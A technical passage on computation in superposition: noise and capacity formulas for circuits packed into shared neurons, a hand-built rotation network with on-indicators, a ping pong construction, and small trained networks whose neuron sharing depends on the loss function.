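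Most of these copies are at neurons that no active circuit uses. The total input to those neurons stays below the threshold, so the ReLU outputs zero and removes the noise completely. The design by Hänni and colleagues used a separate correction layer for this.

But some of the copies are at neurons that an active circuit is using. These neurons have to let the circuit's signal through, and the noise comes through with it. In the example, the five active circuits use at most 30 of the 1,000 neurons in each block, so at most 3 percent of the neurons let noise through.

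The size of this returning noise follows from counting overlaps:

1. Each circuit shares a neuron with about 3.6 percent of the 5,000 circuits, or 180.
2. Five active circuits therefore cause about 900 cases of spillover in one layer, each with one sixth of an active circuit's activation.
3. After the reshuffle, an active circuit has 180 new neighbours. About 900/5,000 of them, or 32, carry spillover from the previous layer.
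4. Each of these writes its error to the one neuron it shares with the active circuit. Averaging over six copies reduces the error by another factor of six, to 1/36 of an active circuit's activation.

The total variance is 32.4 × (1/36)² = 0.025, if the weights neither enlarge nor shrink the errors on average. The general formula is the spillover variance in each idle circuit, zd/D, times the average squared overlap with the active circuit, d/D, times the number of circuits, T:

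returning variance ≈ zTd²/D² per layer.

If circuits kept the same neighbours in every layer, nearly all 180 neighbours of an active circuit would carry that circuit's own spillover and return it directly, making the variance about six times as large. Uncorrelated weights make the 32 errors partly cancel. If the errors all had the same sign, they would add up to 0.9, almost as much as the signal. *Rotations in Superposition* avoids the need for uncorrelated weights by splitting off the average weights of all circuits and adding small negative connections elsewhere, so that the errors caused by this shared part average to zero.

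The ReLU removes nearly all the errors in idle circuits at each layer, so they do not build up. It cannot do the same for active circuits, whose values can be anything within a range, because a slightly wrong value is indistinguishable from a correct one. Rounding worked for Hänni and colleagues because their features could only be 0 or 1. In active circuits, each layer adds new noise, and the variance of the accumulated noise at layer l is about (l − 1)zTd²/D².

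| Layer | Variance in idle circuits | Variance in active circuits | Typical error in active circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.005 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

The table gives only the largest term for each layer. Direct spillover between active circuits adds about 0.004 per layer. Interference can also switch one of an active circuit's own neurons on or off at the wrong time, but Linsefors and Bushnaq show that their estimates of the other errors already cover this effect.

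All of this holds only while the noise stays too small to switch on neurons that should be off. Once some of these neurons switch on, they let more noise through, which switches on still more neurons. *Rotations in Superposition* calls this runaway process a "seizure" and reports observing it in hand-built networks.

### Why the number of stored circuits matters

The noise depends on the number of stored circuits, T, because every stored circuit, active or idle, adds a path along which noise can travel, much as idle features did in the AND layer with inputs in superposition. A preliminary note in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes weight superposition as an easily neglected aspect of superposition. In this model, weight superposition causes the largest error.

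Stored circuits only make the noise from active ones worse, so the storage cost and the running cost multiply.

The formula can be rearranged to show how. The circuits have Td² weights per layer and the large network has D², so

returning variance ≈ z × (share of the network's weights that the circuits would fill).

In the example, 500,000 weights are 0.5 percent of 100 million, and five active circuits give 5 × 0.005 = 0.025. At a fixed level of activity, each additional weight in the stored circuits adds the same amount of noise. The number of weights therefore determines how much noise storage adds, even when the circuits fill only a small fraction of the network's weights.

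Storing one more idle circuit adds 0.000005 to the variance per layer. Running one more of the stored circuits adds 0.005, a thousand times as much. This ratio is T/z, the number of stored circuits per active circuit.

The interference from running another circuit depends on how many circuits the network stores. If the network held 2,500 circuits, running one more would add 0.0025 instead of 0.005. In a network with few enough circuits to give each its own neurons, running another would cause no interference. The size of the circuits matters more than their number. Doubling d to 20 with everything else fixed would quadruple the returning noise, because each circuit would have four times as many weights.

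### How many circuits fit

For the circuits to work on typical inputs, zTd²/D² has to be well below 1. The number of circuits that fit is therefore, up to a constant,

T ≈ D²/(zd²).

With the example's values, the right-hand side is 200,000. With that many circuits, the returning noise would equal the signal after a single step. The example has 5,000 circuits, a fortieth of that number.

A stricter requirement is that no active circuit fails on any input. There are about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose five active circuits from 5,000, and each choice gives five chances of an unusually large error. The largest of n independent, normally distributed errors is typically about √(2 ln n) times their standard deviation. Here that factor is about 9, so with a typical error of 0.16 in the second layer, the largest error on any input would be about 1.4 times the signal.

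The logarithm of the number of choices grows roughly as z log T, which adds another factor of z to the noise condition. Ignoring logarithms, the capacity becomes

T ≈ D²/(z²d²).

Going from five active circuits to six reduces the number of circuits that fit in the large network by 17 percent under the typical-error formula and by 31 percent under the worst-case formula. Linsefors and Bushnaq treat the worst-case estimate as approximate because errors on different inputs are not fully independent.

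The logarithms that these formulas omit make a large difference at this size. To keep the largest error in the second layer at half the signal, the example network could hold only about 800 circuits, which would all fit without sharing neurons. At D = 100,000, the same calculation allows nearly 50,000 circuits, five times as many as with dedicated neurons. If the guarantee must cover every input, sharing neurons therefore increases the number of circuits only in very wide networks or at very low activity. Allowing occasional failures makes sharing useful under much less extreme conditions.

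For features that a layer only has to store, Linsefors and Bushnaq give a capacity of about

(1/d) × e^(D/(8zd)),

again up to a constant, where each feature has d dimensions. With the example's values, this is about 7 billion. Doubling the width to 20,000 neurons multiplies it by 70 billion, while the capacity for circuits only quadruples.

The quadratic growth in D matches, up to a logarithmic factor, the upper bound that Adler and Shavit derived by counting parameter bits, although in the packing model it comes from adding up noise. The two limits are nearly equal when only one circuit is active, but with more active circuits, noise limits this design before the parameter count does.

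### Packing without noise when one circuit runs

Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) shows that the noise can disappear when z = 1. The design divides the layer into blocks and gives each circuit a pair of them. The input comes with labels that identify the pair. In each layer, one label applies a large negative bias to every block except the one that should receive the data, so all other neurons output zero. The data move back and forth between the two blocks, and the circuit performs one step of its computation at each move.

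Every pair of blocks has its own connecting weights, so each pair can hold a different circuit. A thousand blocks form 499,500 pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of blocks, as capacity does in the noisy design. Idle circuits keep their weights in this network too, but the negative bias prevents those weights from having any effect. The design needs extra layers to move the input from its fixed starting position into the right block and the output back.

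Gibson says that the construction does not directly extend to several active circuits. If two circuits were active, the network would have to keep two blocks open in each layer, and the weights connecting those blocks would mix the circuits' data. The T in the noise formula can therefore be avoided when only one circuit runs, but how far it can be avoided when several run is still an open question.

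Gibson also doubts any design that leaves noise in the middle layers. Neural networks can greatly amplify small errors, and formulas that omit constant factors don't show by how much. The figure of 0.025 in the example depends on the circuits not amplifying errors in this way.

A commenter notes that if the designer of such a model may encode the input freely, the input could contain a complete description of the circuit to run. The large network would then only need to implement a general-purpose emulator, and the number of circuits it could run would no longer depend on its weights. A real network would have to store those descriptions somewhere, so a fair count must either fix the input format or include the information the input carries.

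### Few neurons per circuit

Linsefors and Bushnaq predict that each circuit will use only a small fraction of the neurons in any network that computes in superposition over several layers. They reason that a connection that transmits signal also transmits noise. The neurons of active circuits have to stay open, so less noise gets through when each circuit uses fewer neurons.

In the example, each circuit has six copies in each block of 1,000 neurons. If each had 100 copies instead, five active circuits would open about 40 percent of the layer, and only about 100 circuits would fit under the rule that two circuits share at most one neuron per block.

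The prediction is about how many neurons each circuit uses, and it does not require most neurons to be inactive. About 20 percent of the neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, are active at a time, compared with 3 percent in the example. Linsefors and Bushnaq explain that a network can also suppress noise with pairs of neurons. The combination ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is constant below 0 and above 1, so it removes small errors in both regions, even though both neurons are active above 1.

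The evidence for the prediction is preliminary. Linsefors trained small networks with one computational layer and found that their circuits did not settle on small sets of neurons. The circuits did so after Linsefors added noise to the inputs to imitate the errors that a later layer would receive. Both outcomes fit the theory, because a one-layer network has no noise from earlier layers to suppress unless it is added. But the training objective also allowed the networks to put two circuits on exactly the same neurons, which Linsefors does not regard as real computation in superposition.

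The argument also applies only to plain layers of neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq did not analyse other transformer operations that might reduce noise, such as the rescaling of activations between layers and the softmax in attention, which can concentrate weight on a few tokens.

### Circuits that depend on one another

The model treats the circuits as separate programs that share one network. Bushnaq and Mendel note that the circuits could also form chains, where one circuit's output is another's input. Specifying the connections between circuits then takes information too, and Linsefors and Bushnaq warn that their count may not carry over to this case unless it includes that information.

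Similar circuits could share machinery and so need fewer weights. They could also make the noise worse, because their errors would tend to have the same sign and add up instead of cancelling. In the example with 32 returning errors, the total ranges from 0.16 when the signs are random to 0.9 when they all agree. Circuits that are usually active together would also change the calculation, and Bushnaq and Mendel say a different layout might then be better.

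The model also fixes the set of active circuits at the start of the forward pass. In a language model, later circuits probably depend on the results of earlier ones. The network would then have to compute which circuits to switch on from noisy readouts, and an error would add another active circuit.

The existence of a design does not mean that training would find it, as Shi and colleagues point out about all the explicit constructions for computing in superposition. Trained networks might use less efficient layouts, or they might exploit regularities in their data that a general-purpose design cannot.

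Language models store many facts, which makes fact storage a good test case. In *Challenge* (2026), small one-layer networks had to memorise random labels for pairs of tokens, so they had no regularities to exploit. The number of facts a trained network could hold grew roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. Networks with hand-written weights showed the same growth when 90 percent accuracy was enough, but held about a tenth as many facts. They identified the right label by checking that a particular set of neurons was at exactly zero, which again uses the flat part of the ReLU. Trained networks seemed to rely on patterns of active neurons instead. These results test the limit set by the number of parameters, but not the noise that returns through idle weights, because each input calls for only one fact and the networks have a single layer.

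Real facts are less independent. *Rotations in Superposition* gives the example of the Eiffel Tower's location and France's capital, which are both "Paris". A network doesn't need a separate circuit for each fact, because one set of neurons could serve every lookup that ends in "Paris". Looking up a fact may also take only a layer or two, which leaves few layers for errors to build up over.

Bushnaq reports early results suggesting that T is low in practice. When Bushnaq split the weights of GPT-2 Small into the simplest possible parts, a layer rarely had more parts than neurons. Larger models may have more parts per neuron, but Bushnaq doubts that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight. If the circuits in a layer together need no more neurons than the layer has (Td ≤ D), the returning noise is no larger than the original spillover. The number of stored circuits would then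 matter little, and most of the remaining interference would come from active circuits.

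## A hand-built test with conditional rotations

The noise formulas for packed circuits hold only while errors stay small. To see how long the formulas hold, Linsefors and Bushnaq built a network with hand-written weights instead of trained ones, and published the results in December 2025 as *Rotations in Superposition*. The network follows a modified version of the design in *Circuits in Superposition 2*.

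The network has 1,000 neurons per layer and stores 557 circuits, each with four neurons per layer. If each circuit had its own neurons, only 250 would fit. Each circuit takes a two-dimensional vector and rotates it once per layer, five times in all, by an angle that differs between circuits. Linsefors and Bushnaq chose rotations only because they wanted an easy circuit to test. Each circuit neuron has six copies in the large network, and with that many copies, their method of allocating neurons can fit at most 557 circuits at this width.

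### A switch for each circuit

A plain rotation fails the requirement that idle circuits block small noise, because it leaves a vector's length unchanged. An idle circuit that picked up an error of size 0.1 would pass on an error of size 0.1.

Linsefors and Bushnaq therefore gave each circuit an on-indicator, α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is idle. If r is one coordinate of the rotated vector, the circuit computes

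ReLU(r + 2α − 1) − α.

When α is 1, this becomes ReLU(r + 1) − 1. The vector has length at most 1, so r + 1 is never negative and the result is r. When α is 0, the expression becomes ReLU(r − 1), which is zero for every r up to 1. So an idle circuit blocks all the noise in its vector, as long as its on-indicator stays at 0.

The on-indicator also has to survive from layer to layer. A single neuron computing ReLU(2α − 1) turns 0 into 0 and 1 into 1, but it doubles any error near 1. An indicator of 0.97 would become 0.94 after one layer and 0.04 after five, and the circuit would have almost switched itself off. Two neurons solve this by computing a step function:

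ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

The result is 0 for any α up to 0.25, rises to 1 at α = 0.75 and stays there. Each layer therefore removes any error smaller than 0.25.

Two of each circuit's four neurons only track whether the circuit is on. Using four neurons per circuit instead of two divides the number of circuits that fit by four. Linsefors and Bushnaq concede that using two neurons to copy one yes-or-no value may look silly, but they wanted to test a general method. They also tried a design better suited to rotations, and its errors looked similar overall, though the average error was smaller by a constant factor.

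The switch also violates the original assumption that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated, because all 557 circuits use the same weights for it and differ only in their angles. The modified design therefore treats the circuits' average weights separately.

### Results with one, two and three active circuits

The error of a circuit is the distance between the vector read out from the network and the correct one. The correct vectors have length 1 and random directions. Always guessing the zero vector therefore gives an error of 1, so a circuit with a larger error is useless.

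The table compares the measurements with the mean squared errors that result from putting the experiment's values into the modified noise formula.

| Active circuits | Rotations for which every circuit beats the baseline | Rotations for which the average circuit does | Predicted squared error, first rotation | Predicted squared error, fifth rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.03 |
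| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.91 |

With three active circuits, at least one circuit failed on some input at the first rotation, but most circuits worked well for two or three rotations.

Linsefors and Bushnaq ran the network once with each of its 557 circuits active alone, but they tested only a sample of the combinations. They ran 55,700 random pairs and 55,700 random triples, out of about 155,000 possible pairs and nearly 29 million possible triples. The worst error over all combinations could be larger than the worst one they found, so the failures are better established than the successes.

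According to the formula, the average circuit should beat the baseline for all five rotations in every row. The measured errors matched this prediction in the first layer with one active circuit. They were often larger than predicted when more circuits were active, and from the third layer on they grew faster than linearly with depth. With one active circuit, the average squared error was at least 1 by the fifth rotation, more than thirty times the prediction.

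Linsefors and Bushnaq guessed one term of the formula, the noise that active circuits cause in one another through their average weights. In a numerical check, the guess was off by up to 50 percent when errors were large. This inaccuracy can't explain the thirtyfold gap, because the term is zero when only one circuit is active.

### The noise from the switches

The formula does explain why a second active circuit adds so much interference. An active circuit's on-indicator opens the circuit's neurons by adding 2 to the input of each of the two neurons that hold the vector. The squared length of this signal is 2² + 2² = 8, while that of the rotated vector is 1. Both signals spill over wherever two active circuits share a neuron, so eight ninths of the direct spillover between them comes from the on-indicator.

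With two circuits active, storing one more idle circuit adds about 0.00016 to the predicted squared error per layer. Running one more of the stored circuits adds about 0.1, roughly 600 times as much. These figures apply only while errors are small, and this network's errors grew too large within a few layers.

### How idle circuits wake up

Spillover from one active circuit makes an idle circuit's on-indicator read 1/6, which the step function removes. Spillover from two can make it read 1/3, which is above 0.25 and gets through. Any two circuits in this network have a 13 percent chance of sharing a neuron in a given block, so about ten idle circuits are exposed this way when two circuits are active, and about 27 when three are active.

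Smaller errors can also combine, because each large neuron belongs to about 13 circuits and its ReLU acts on their total input. Several idle circuits with indicator errors below 0.25 can together switch the neuron on, even when only one circuit is active.

A partly switched-on indicator lowers the barrier that keeps noise out of the circuit's vector. The idle circuit then puts values on neurons that other circuits read, which pushes more indicators over the threshold. Linsefors and Bushnaq tracked the resulting seizure by counting the neurons that were on. One active circuit should switch on 24 of the 1,000 neurons in a layer, but in many settings the noise switched on others.

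They think that seizures start in the on-indicators of idle circuits and spread from there. The indicators of active circuits are affected later, because noise raises both neurons of an active indicator by the same amount and subtracting one from the other cancels it. As predicted, these indicators had no error in the early layers, but they too became noisy in deeper layers.

### Whether a larger network would do better

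Linsefors and Bushnaq conclude that fitting about 2D/d circuits, twice as many as with dedicated neurons, was already hard. For this network with one active circuit, the capacity formula D²/(zd²) gives 62,500, up to a constant. The 2D/d circuits are less than 1 percent of that number.

In the comments, they say that the framework works as long as T(d/D)² is below 0.004. For a network of this size, the limit is 250 circuits, the same number that would fit with dedicated neurons. But the limit grows with the square of the width. If the same threshold held at a width of 10,000, the network could store 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as with dedicated neurons. They could not test this because they ran their networks on a laptop.

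Adding layers that only remove noise might keep the circuits working to a much greater depth. These layers could round the on-indicators, but they could round the rotated vectors only if the designer first restricted those vectors to certain angles. Linsefors and Bushnaq doubt that error correction would make room for many more circuits.

One commenter suggested protecting the on-indicators by giving each circuit more indicator neurons and averaging them. Linsefors and Bushnaq replied that the network already averages each indicator over six pairs of neurons and that adding more would not make the noise more independent. They agreed that using more of the network for indicators and less for vectors might help.

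The commenter also proposed recording early on which circuits are active, before noise builds up, and keeping that record through the later layers. The network could store the correct indicators in superposition at the start, since a separate neuron for each circuit would defeat the purpose of sharing, and copy them from layer to layer without recomputing them. Linsefors and Bushnaq say this would prevent seizures in the indicators. They did not do it because it requires the set of active circuits to stay fixed, which they do not expect in a real network. The commenter pointed out that the record would still help if circuits could switch off partway through but not on, since it would rule out every circuit that was idle at the start.

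### The ping pong construction in detail

Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* grew out of the same discussion. It presents the noise-free design for a single active circuit and shows how the data move between a circuit's two blocks.

The input consists of the d numbers to process, x, and two labels that identify a starting block i and a second block j. After a loading layer has put x into block i, the first step of the circuit produces

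ReLU(W(i, j)x + b(i, j))

in block j. The label for j silences every other block, and the label for i supplies the bias b(i, j). In the next step the labels trade roles and the result returns to block i through a different set of weights. A circuit with L layers needs L + 2 layers in the large network, including one for loading and one for unloading.

The order of the two blocks matters, because a circuit that starts in i and one that starts in j use different weights at every step. A block can also pair with itself. The number of circuits is therefore exactly D²/d², about twice the number of unordered pairs. A thousand blocks give a million circuits.

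In the simplest version, each label has one neuron per block, so the two labels add 2D/d neurons to the layer. Gibson found that the label that only silences blocks can be a binary number instead. Each block receives a large negative bias for every digit that differs from its own number, which silences every block except the matching one. The label that supplies the bias b(i, j) still needs one neuron per block. The two labels switch formats at each layer as their roles change.

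Gibson tested a one-layer version with 16,384 random circuits of width 8. Giving each circuit its own neurons would take 131,072 neurons. The network had 1,280, including 256 that held the labels, and binary labels would reduce the total to 1,159. One layer is enough for a test because its output has the same format as its input, so further layers can repeat the step.

Gibson also compared the number of circuits the design can store with the maximum that the network's parameters could specify. For circuits with six layers of eight neurons, that maximum is 1.5 times what the design achieves in a very wide network. So when only one circuit is active, the number of parameters can be nearly the only limit on storage.

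The result depends on the input specifying which circuit to run. One objection is that the input could then describe the whole circuit, which Gibson called a pretty good argument against the setup. The problem would be partly avoided by considering only circuits that are very deep relative to the network's width, but Gibson considers that fix hacky.

### Adding an always-on circuit

Suppose that a second circuit, moving between blocks p and q, runs on every input. In the first step both j and q have to be open. If the second circuit's data are y, block j now receives

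W(i, j)x + W(p, j)y.

The second term is the always-on circuit's data passed through the weights of the unrelated circuit stored at the pair (p, j). It is about as large as the signal, and no averaging reduces it. Block q also receives x through the wrong weights. In the rotation network, spillover was one sixth of the signal and occurred only where circuits shared neurons. Here both circuits would fail at the first step on almost every input.

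Because the designer knows in advance that this circuit will always run, the designer can give it its own block, permanently open and with no connections to the other blocks. The circuit would then cause no interference, but other circuits could not use any pair that includes its block. In a network with a thousand blocks, that rules out 1,999 of the million pairs, so the always-on circuit would take the place of about 2,000 circuits that run on demand, or 0.2 percent of the total. In a network the size of Gibson's test, it would take the place of 255 of the 16,384 circuits, or 1.6 percent.

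A long-term goal would have to influence the other circuits. The connections from its block to the others could carry its output to whichever block is open. These connections would use parameters, but their effect would be intended rather than noise.

Reserving a block works only for a circuit the designer can identify in advance. If the second circuit could be any of the million, the network might need two complete copies of the design, with twice as many weights. Gibson suspects it would be quite difficult to keep the number of weights from growing in proportion to the number of active circuits.

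The same remedy would work in the rotation network. Reserving four of its 1,000 neurons for an always-on circuit would leave 249 neurons in each block for the other circuits to share and raise their predicted squared error by about 1 percent. If the always-on circuit instead shared neurons with the other circuits, the predicted squared error after five rotations would rise from 0.03 to 0.47 on inputs that activate one other circuit.

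## Small networks trained to compute more functions than they have neurons

The designs for logic gates and packed circuits prove that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. It might instead produce a network that computes fewer functions, each with its own neurons and no interference. Researchers have tested this on small networks, where they choose the functions and know what every output should be. The functions share neurons in some of these networks but not in others, depending largely on how the training objective counts errors.

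### The absolute-value network

In an early test, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Each feature was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. If features don't share neurons, each absolute value takes two, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features exactly. Training minimized squared error and weighted each feature a fifth less than the one before it, so the features after the twentieth carried only about 1 percent of the total weight.

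Each neuron served a single feature when the features were usually present. When they were sparse enough, the network used the same neurons for several features and computed more absolute values than it could have with dedicated neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to serve only those, while some of the others served many features. Many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and a few secondary features with small ones.

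Elhage and colleagues worked out how one such network used unequal weights to limit interference between features that share a neuron. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2a − b/2) for two features a and b. The output for a takes half of the neuron's activation, and the output for b takes twice the activation. If only a is present and positive, the activation is 2a. The output for a is then correct, but the output for b receives 4a when it should be 0. If only b is present and negative, the output for b is correct and the output for a receives an error of |b|/4. With equal weights, each error would be as large as the feature causing it, so the unequal weights reduce the error in the output for a but increase the error in the output for b.

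Another neuron corrects most of the error in the output for b. When a is positive, it subtracts a large amount from that output. A final ReLU then turns any negative total into 0, which is the correct answer when b is absent. The remaining error occurs when both features are present, because the network then outputs 0 instead of |b|. This error is at most 1, whereas the unwanted 4a could be as large as 4.

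Elhage and colleagues induced sharing by making the features sparser. This also changed the task, so the losses before and after are not comparable, and the experiment does not show how much the network gained by sharing.

### How often a feature is active

All features in the absolute-value network were equally likely to be present, and the ones with their own neurons were the most important. Raising either a feature's importance or its frequency increases the loss from getting it wrong, but raising its frequency also makes it interfere with other features more often.

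The only network in which Elhage and colleagues varied the frequency of a single feature was one that stores features without computing anything from them. It represented five features in two dimensions, and their directions formed a regular pentagon when each feature was present in 5 percent of inputs. As one feature became more frequent, the other four directions moved away from its direction, and they moved closer as it became rarer. Below a certain frequency, the network stopped representing that feature.

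The earlier example of two features with opposite signs in one dimension shows why frequency matters. Suppose the first feature is present with probability q and the second with probability p. If they share the dimension, the network loses both whenever they occur together, so the expected squared error is 2qp. If the network gives the dimension to the first feature and drops the second, the error is p. Sharing is better only when q is below one half, however small p is.

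An always-on circuit is the extreme case, with q = 1. (A feature with the same value on every input would need no dimension, since a bias could supply it, but the values in a useful circuit vary.) The storage experiment and this calculation both suggest that training would tend to give such a circuit its own neurons. Neither the absolute-value network nor the experiments below test this, because none of them varies how often a single function is active.

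### Fifty neurons and one hundred functions

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) needed a network with many overlapping functions to test a method for splitting a network's weights into parts. They trained 50 ReLU neurons on 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. For each input x, the target was x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carried x straight to the output, so the neurons only had to compute ReLU(x). The inputs entered a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along fixed random directions, and the network read its outputs along the same directions.

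Braun and colleagues compared the network with a baseline that computes 50 of the functions exactly, with one neuron each, and ignores the other 50. Ignoring a function gives an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is present, so the baseline's average over all 100 functions is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, and each of its neurons contributed to several functions. They suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

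Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to the residual connection. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the residual connection delivers each input with a little of the other 99 mixed in. The targets contain no such mixture, and the neurons have to correct for it. In effect, they are fitting

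ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M depends only on the overlaps. A plain network with one layer of neurons, trained on these targets, reproduced the original results.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. When they trained a network with the mixture and then continued training without it, the loss immediately returned to the baseline. With random mixtures, the loss fell as the entries of M grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose as they grew further. The neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 most prominent directions of the mixture.

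Shi and colleagues caution that these curves come from single runs and have no error bars. The mechanism is also only partly understood, since weights that Bhagat and colleagues derived from M alone outperformed the baseline but did not match the trained network. But the test with M = 0 is enough to show that the original gain was not evidence that 50 neurons were computing 100 ReLUs.

### Training on the fourth power of the error

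In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then obtained sharing in a modified version of the network. Heimersheim also co-wrote both earlier papers. They removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x). Each input was present 2 percent of the time, so two were active on average. They also replaced squared error with the fourth power of the error, an idea they credit to a comment by Bushnaq in their post about the work.

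The network trained on squared error computed only half of the 100 functions, while the one trained on the fourth power of the error computed all of them about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how unevenly the error fell across functions by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half the functions have no error and the other half all have the same large error. It was 0.999 for the network trained on squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for networks trained with exponents from 2.5 to 8.

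The weights trained on the fourth power form a simple code in which 5 to 7 neurons encode each function and each neuron helps encode 10 to 12 functions. An input's weight is about 0.34 on the neurons that encode its function and about −0.02 on the others. This resembles the random sparse wiring for AND gates, but here the values are continuous and no layer corrects errors.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim confirmed that the choice of neurons identifies the function. When they placed the activations for one function on the neurons of another with an equally long code, the second function's output was always the strongest.

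With loss measured as the fourth power of the error, the solution that drops half the functions has 28 times the loss of the trained network. Adding a constant to the dropped outputs lowers this to 26 times. The details of the code matter much less. A network with the same codes as the trained one but only three adjustable numbers, two for the input weights and one for the readout strength, has 1.13 times the trained network's loss. A hand-designed code with five neurons per function and little overlap has 1.12 times the loss, and a random code of the same length has 1.9 times.

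### Why squared error favours dropping functions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attribute the effect of the objective to how heavily it weights large errors. Sharing replaces a few large errors with many small ones. One error of size 1 counts as much as 100 errors of size 0.1 under squared error, and as much as 10,000 of them under the fourth power.

A bound on linear readouts from Borobia and colleagues allows a more exact comparison. Suppose that a single input is active with value 1, and let s be the value at its own output, which should also be 1. If F functions share N neurons, the squared errors that leak into the other outputs add up, on average over the functions, to at least

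s² × (F − N)/N.

With 100 functions and 50 neurons, this is simply s². The total squared error for the active input is therefore at least

(1 − s)² + s²,

which has its minimum of ½ at s = ½. Dropping half the functions gives an error of 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the rest, which also averages ½. Under squared error, then, even the best possible sharing only ties with dropping half the functions when one positive input is active.

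Sharing neurons works less well than dedicating one to each input once inputs with opposite signs occur together. For inputs of 0.8 and −0.5, dedicated neurons give the correct ReLU outputs of 0.8 and 0, but a shared neuron that weights both inputs equally responds to their sum, 0.3.

Under the fourth power, leaks that spread evenly over the other 99 outputs cost very little. The total for one active input becomes

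(1 − s)⁴ + s⁴/99,

which has a minimum of about 0.0056 at s = 0.82. Dropping half the functions still costs ½, about 90 times as much. The measured factor of 28 is smaller, as one would expect from a real network whose leaks are uneven and whose inputs sometimes coincide. The same calculation with an exponent of 2.5 already puts sharing ahead by a factor of nearly three. Squared error is the break-even point, which fits the finding that every exponent above 2 in the experiment led to sharing.

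The calculation also explains why the trained network's outputs are too small. Even when only one input is active, and it is positive, that input's output is only 0.81 times its correct value, close to the predicted 0.82. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain that an active input leaks through shared neurons into the outputs of the many inactive inputs. Shrinking every output shrinks these leaks. In the idealised calculation, scaling the outputs from full strength to 0.81 reduces the leaks' contribution to the loss from 0.0101 to 0.0043 and adds only 0.0013 to the loss for the missing signal.

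A network with outputs at 0.81 of full strength would have a squared error at least 38 percent higher than one that dropped half the functions. So training produces a network with interference when the objective penalizes dropped functions heavily enough, and otherwise produces one that avoids interference by computing fewer functions.

The tie under squared error also depends on the linear readout, because nothing after it can remove the leaks. The absolute-value network had a ReLU on every output that could cut off unwanted signals, which may be why it shared neurons under squared error.

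### The cost of one more function

The bound gives both a storage cost and a running cost for this kind of network. If k inputs are active at strength 1 and their leaks are uncorrelated, the total squared leakage is at least about

k × s² × (F − N)/N.

With 100 functions, 50 neurons and two active inputs, this is 2s². Storing a 101st function adds 0.04s², while running a third adds s², 25 times as much.

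An always-on function that shared neurons would add its s² on every input. Giving it its own neuron would leave the other 99 functions to share 49 neurons, which would raise the leakage from each active function by only 2 percent. A dedicated neuron is clearly better here, as it was in the hand-built rotation network.

Borobia and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to report which binary features were on, with twice as many features as neurons. From the trained weights, they calculated the smallest number of simultaneously active features at which there is some feature that no linear rule with a threshold can always recover. The table gives this number for several widths, with random, untrained weights for comparison.

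| Neurons | Trained on squared error | Trained on fourth power | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 1.07 | 10.5 | 8.9 |

Training on squared error again left some features almost unrepresented. With fourth-power error, making the network eight times as large raised the limit on active features by a factor of only 2.3. At that rate, doubling the number of active features takes about five times as many neurons. These limits are for the worst case, and the network could tolerate more active features on typical inputs. Random weights already achieved most of the limit, and training added only one or two active features.

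### Rare large errors instead of constant small ones

The training objective for language models scores the probabilities they assign to possible next tokens, rather than using either of these powers. Gibson used an objective of this type in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters* (2026). A small network received a weighted mixture of a few tokens from a large vocabulary and had to assign equal probability to exactly those tokens, whatever their weights.

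The trained network gave each token a random-looking code of a few neurons. The hidden layer roughly marked every neuron in the code of any active token, and a token's score then depended on how much of its code was marked. This is close to a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses a member, but it occasionally accepts a non-member because the members' codes together cover its whole code.

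The network made the same kind of errors. It was nearly exact on most inputs, but on a few it gave an extra token about the same probability as the correct ones. It could also handle more active tokens than it was trained on, so that number was a soft limit.

The number of active tokens strongly affects how many false positives an ideal Bloom filter produces. Suppose the filter has 400 neurons and stores 50,000 tokens, each with a random code of ten neurons. With ten active tokens, the expected number of false positives is about 0.011 per input. With eleven, it is 0.026, more than twice as many. Storing 5,000 more tokens instead would raise the number by only a tenth.

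Gibson could explain the trained network's mechanism only in part, and says that there is no evidence of language models using Bloom filters.

### Dense circuits for AND gates

Functions can share all of a network's neurons rather than small sets of them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, usually with three inputs active. Every neuron contributed to all 4,950 outputs, even when the network had 4,950 neurons, enough for each AND to have its own.

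In a typical solution, each neuron has a weight of about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and about −0.25 for the rest. The output layer reads each AND by the same sign-matching rule that works for random weights. Newgas obtained a similar pattern after freezing the first layer at random values. The learned two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor.

Newgas also used squared error, but weighted the examples so that pairs with both, one or neither input active counted equally. This reduces the penalty for leaks into the thousands of outputs that should be zero, which favours sharing. Training also penalised large weights, which Newgas says encourages a network to spread each computation over many neurons.

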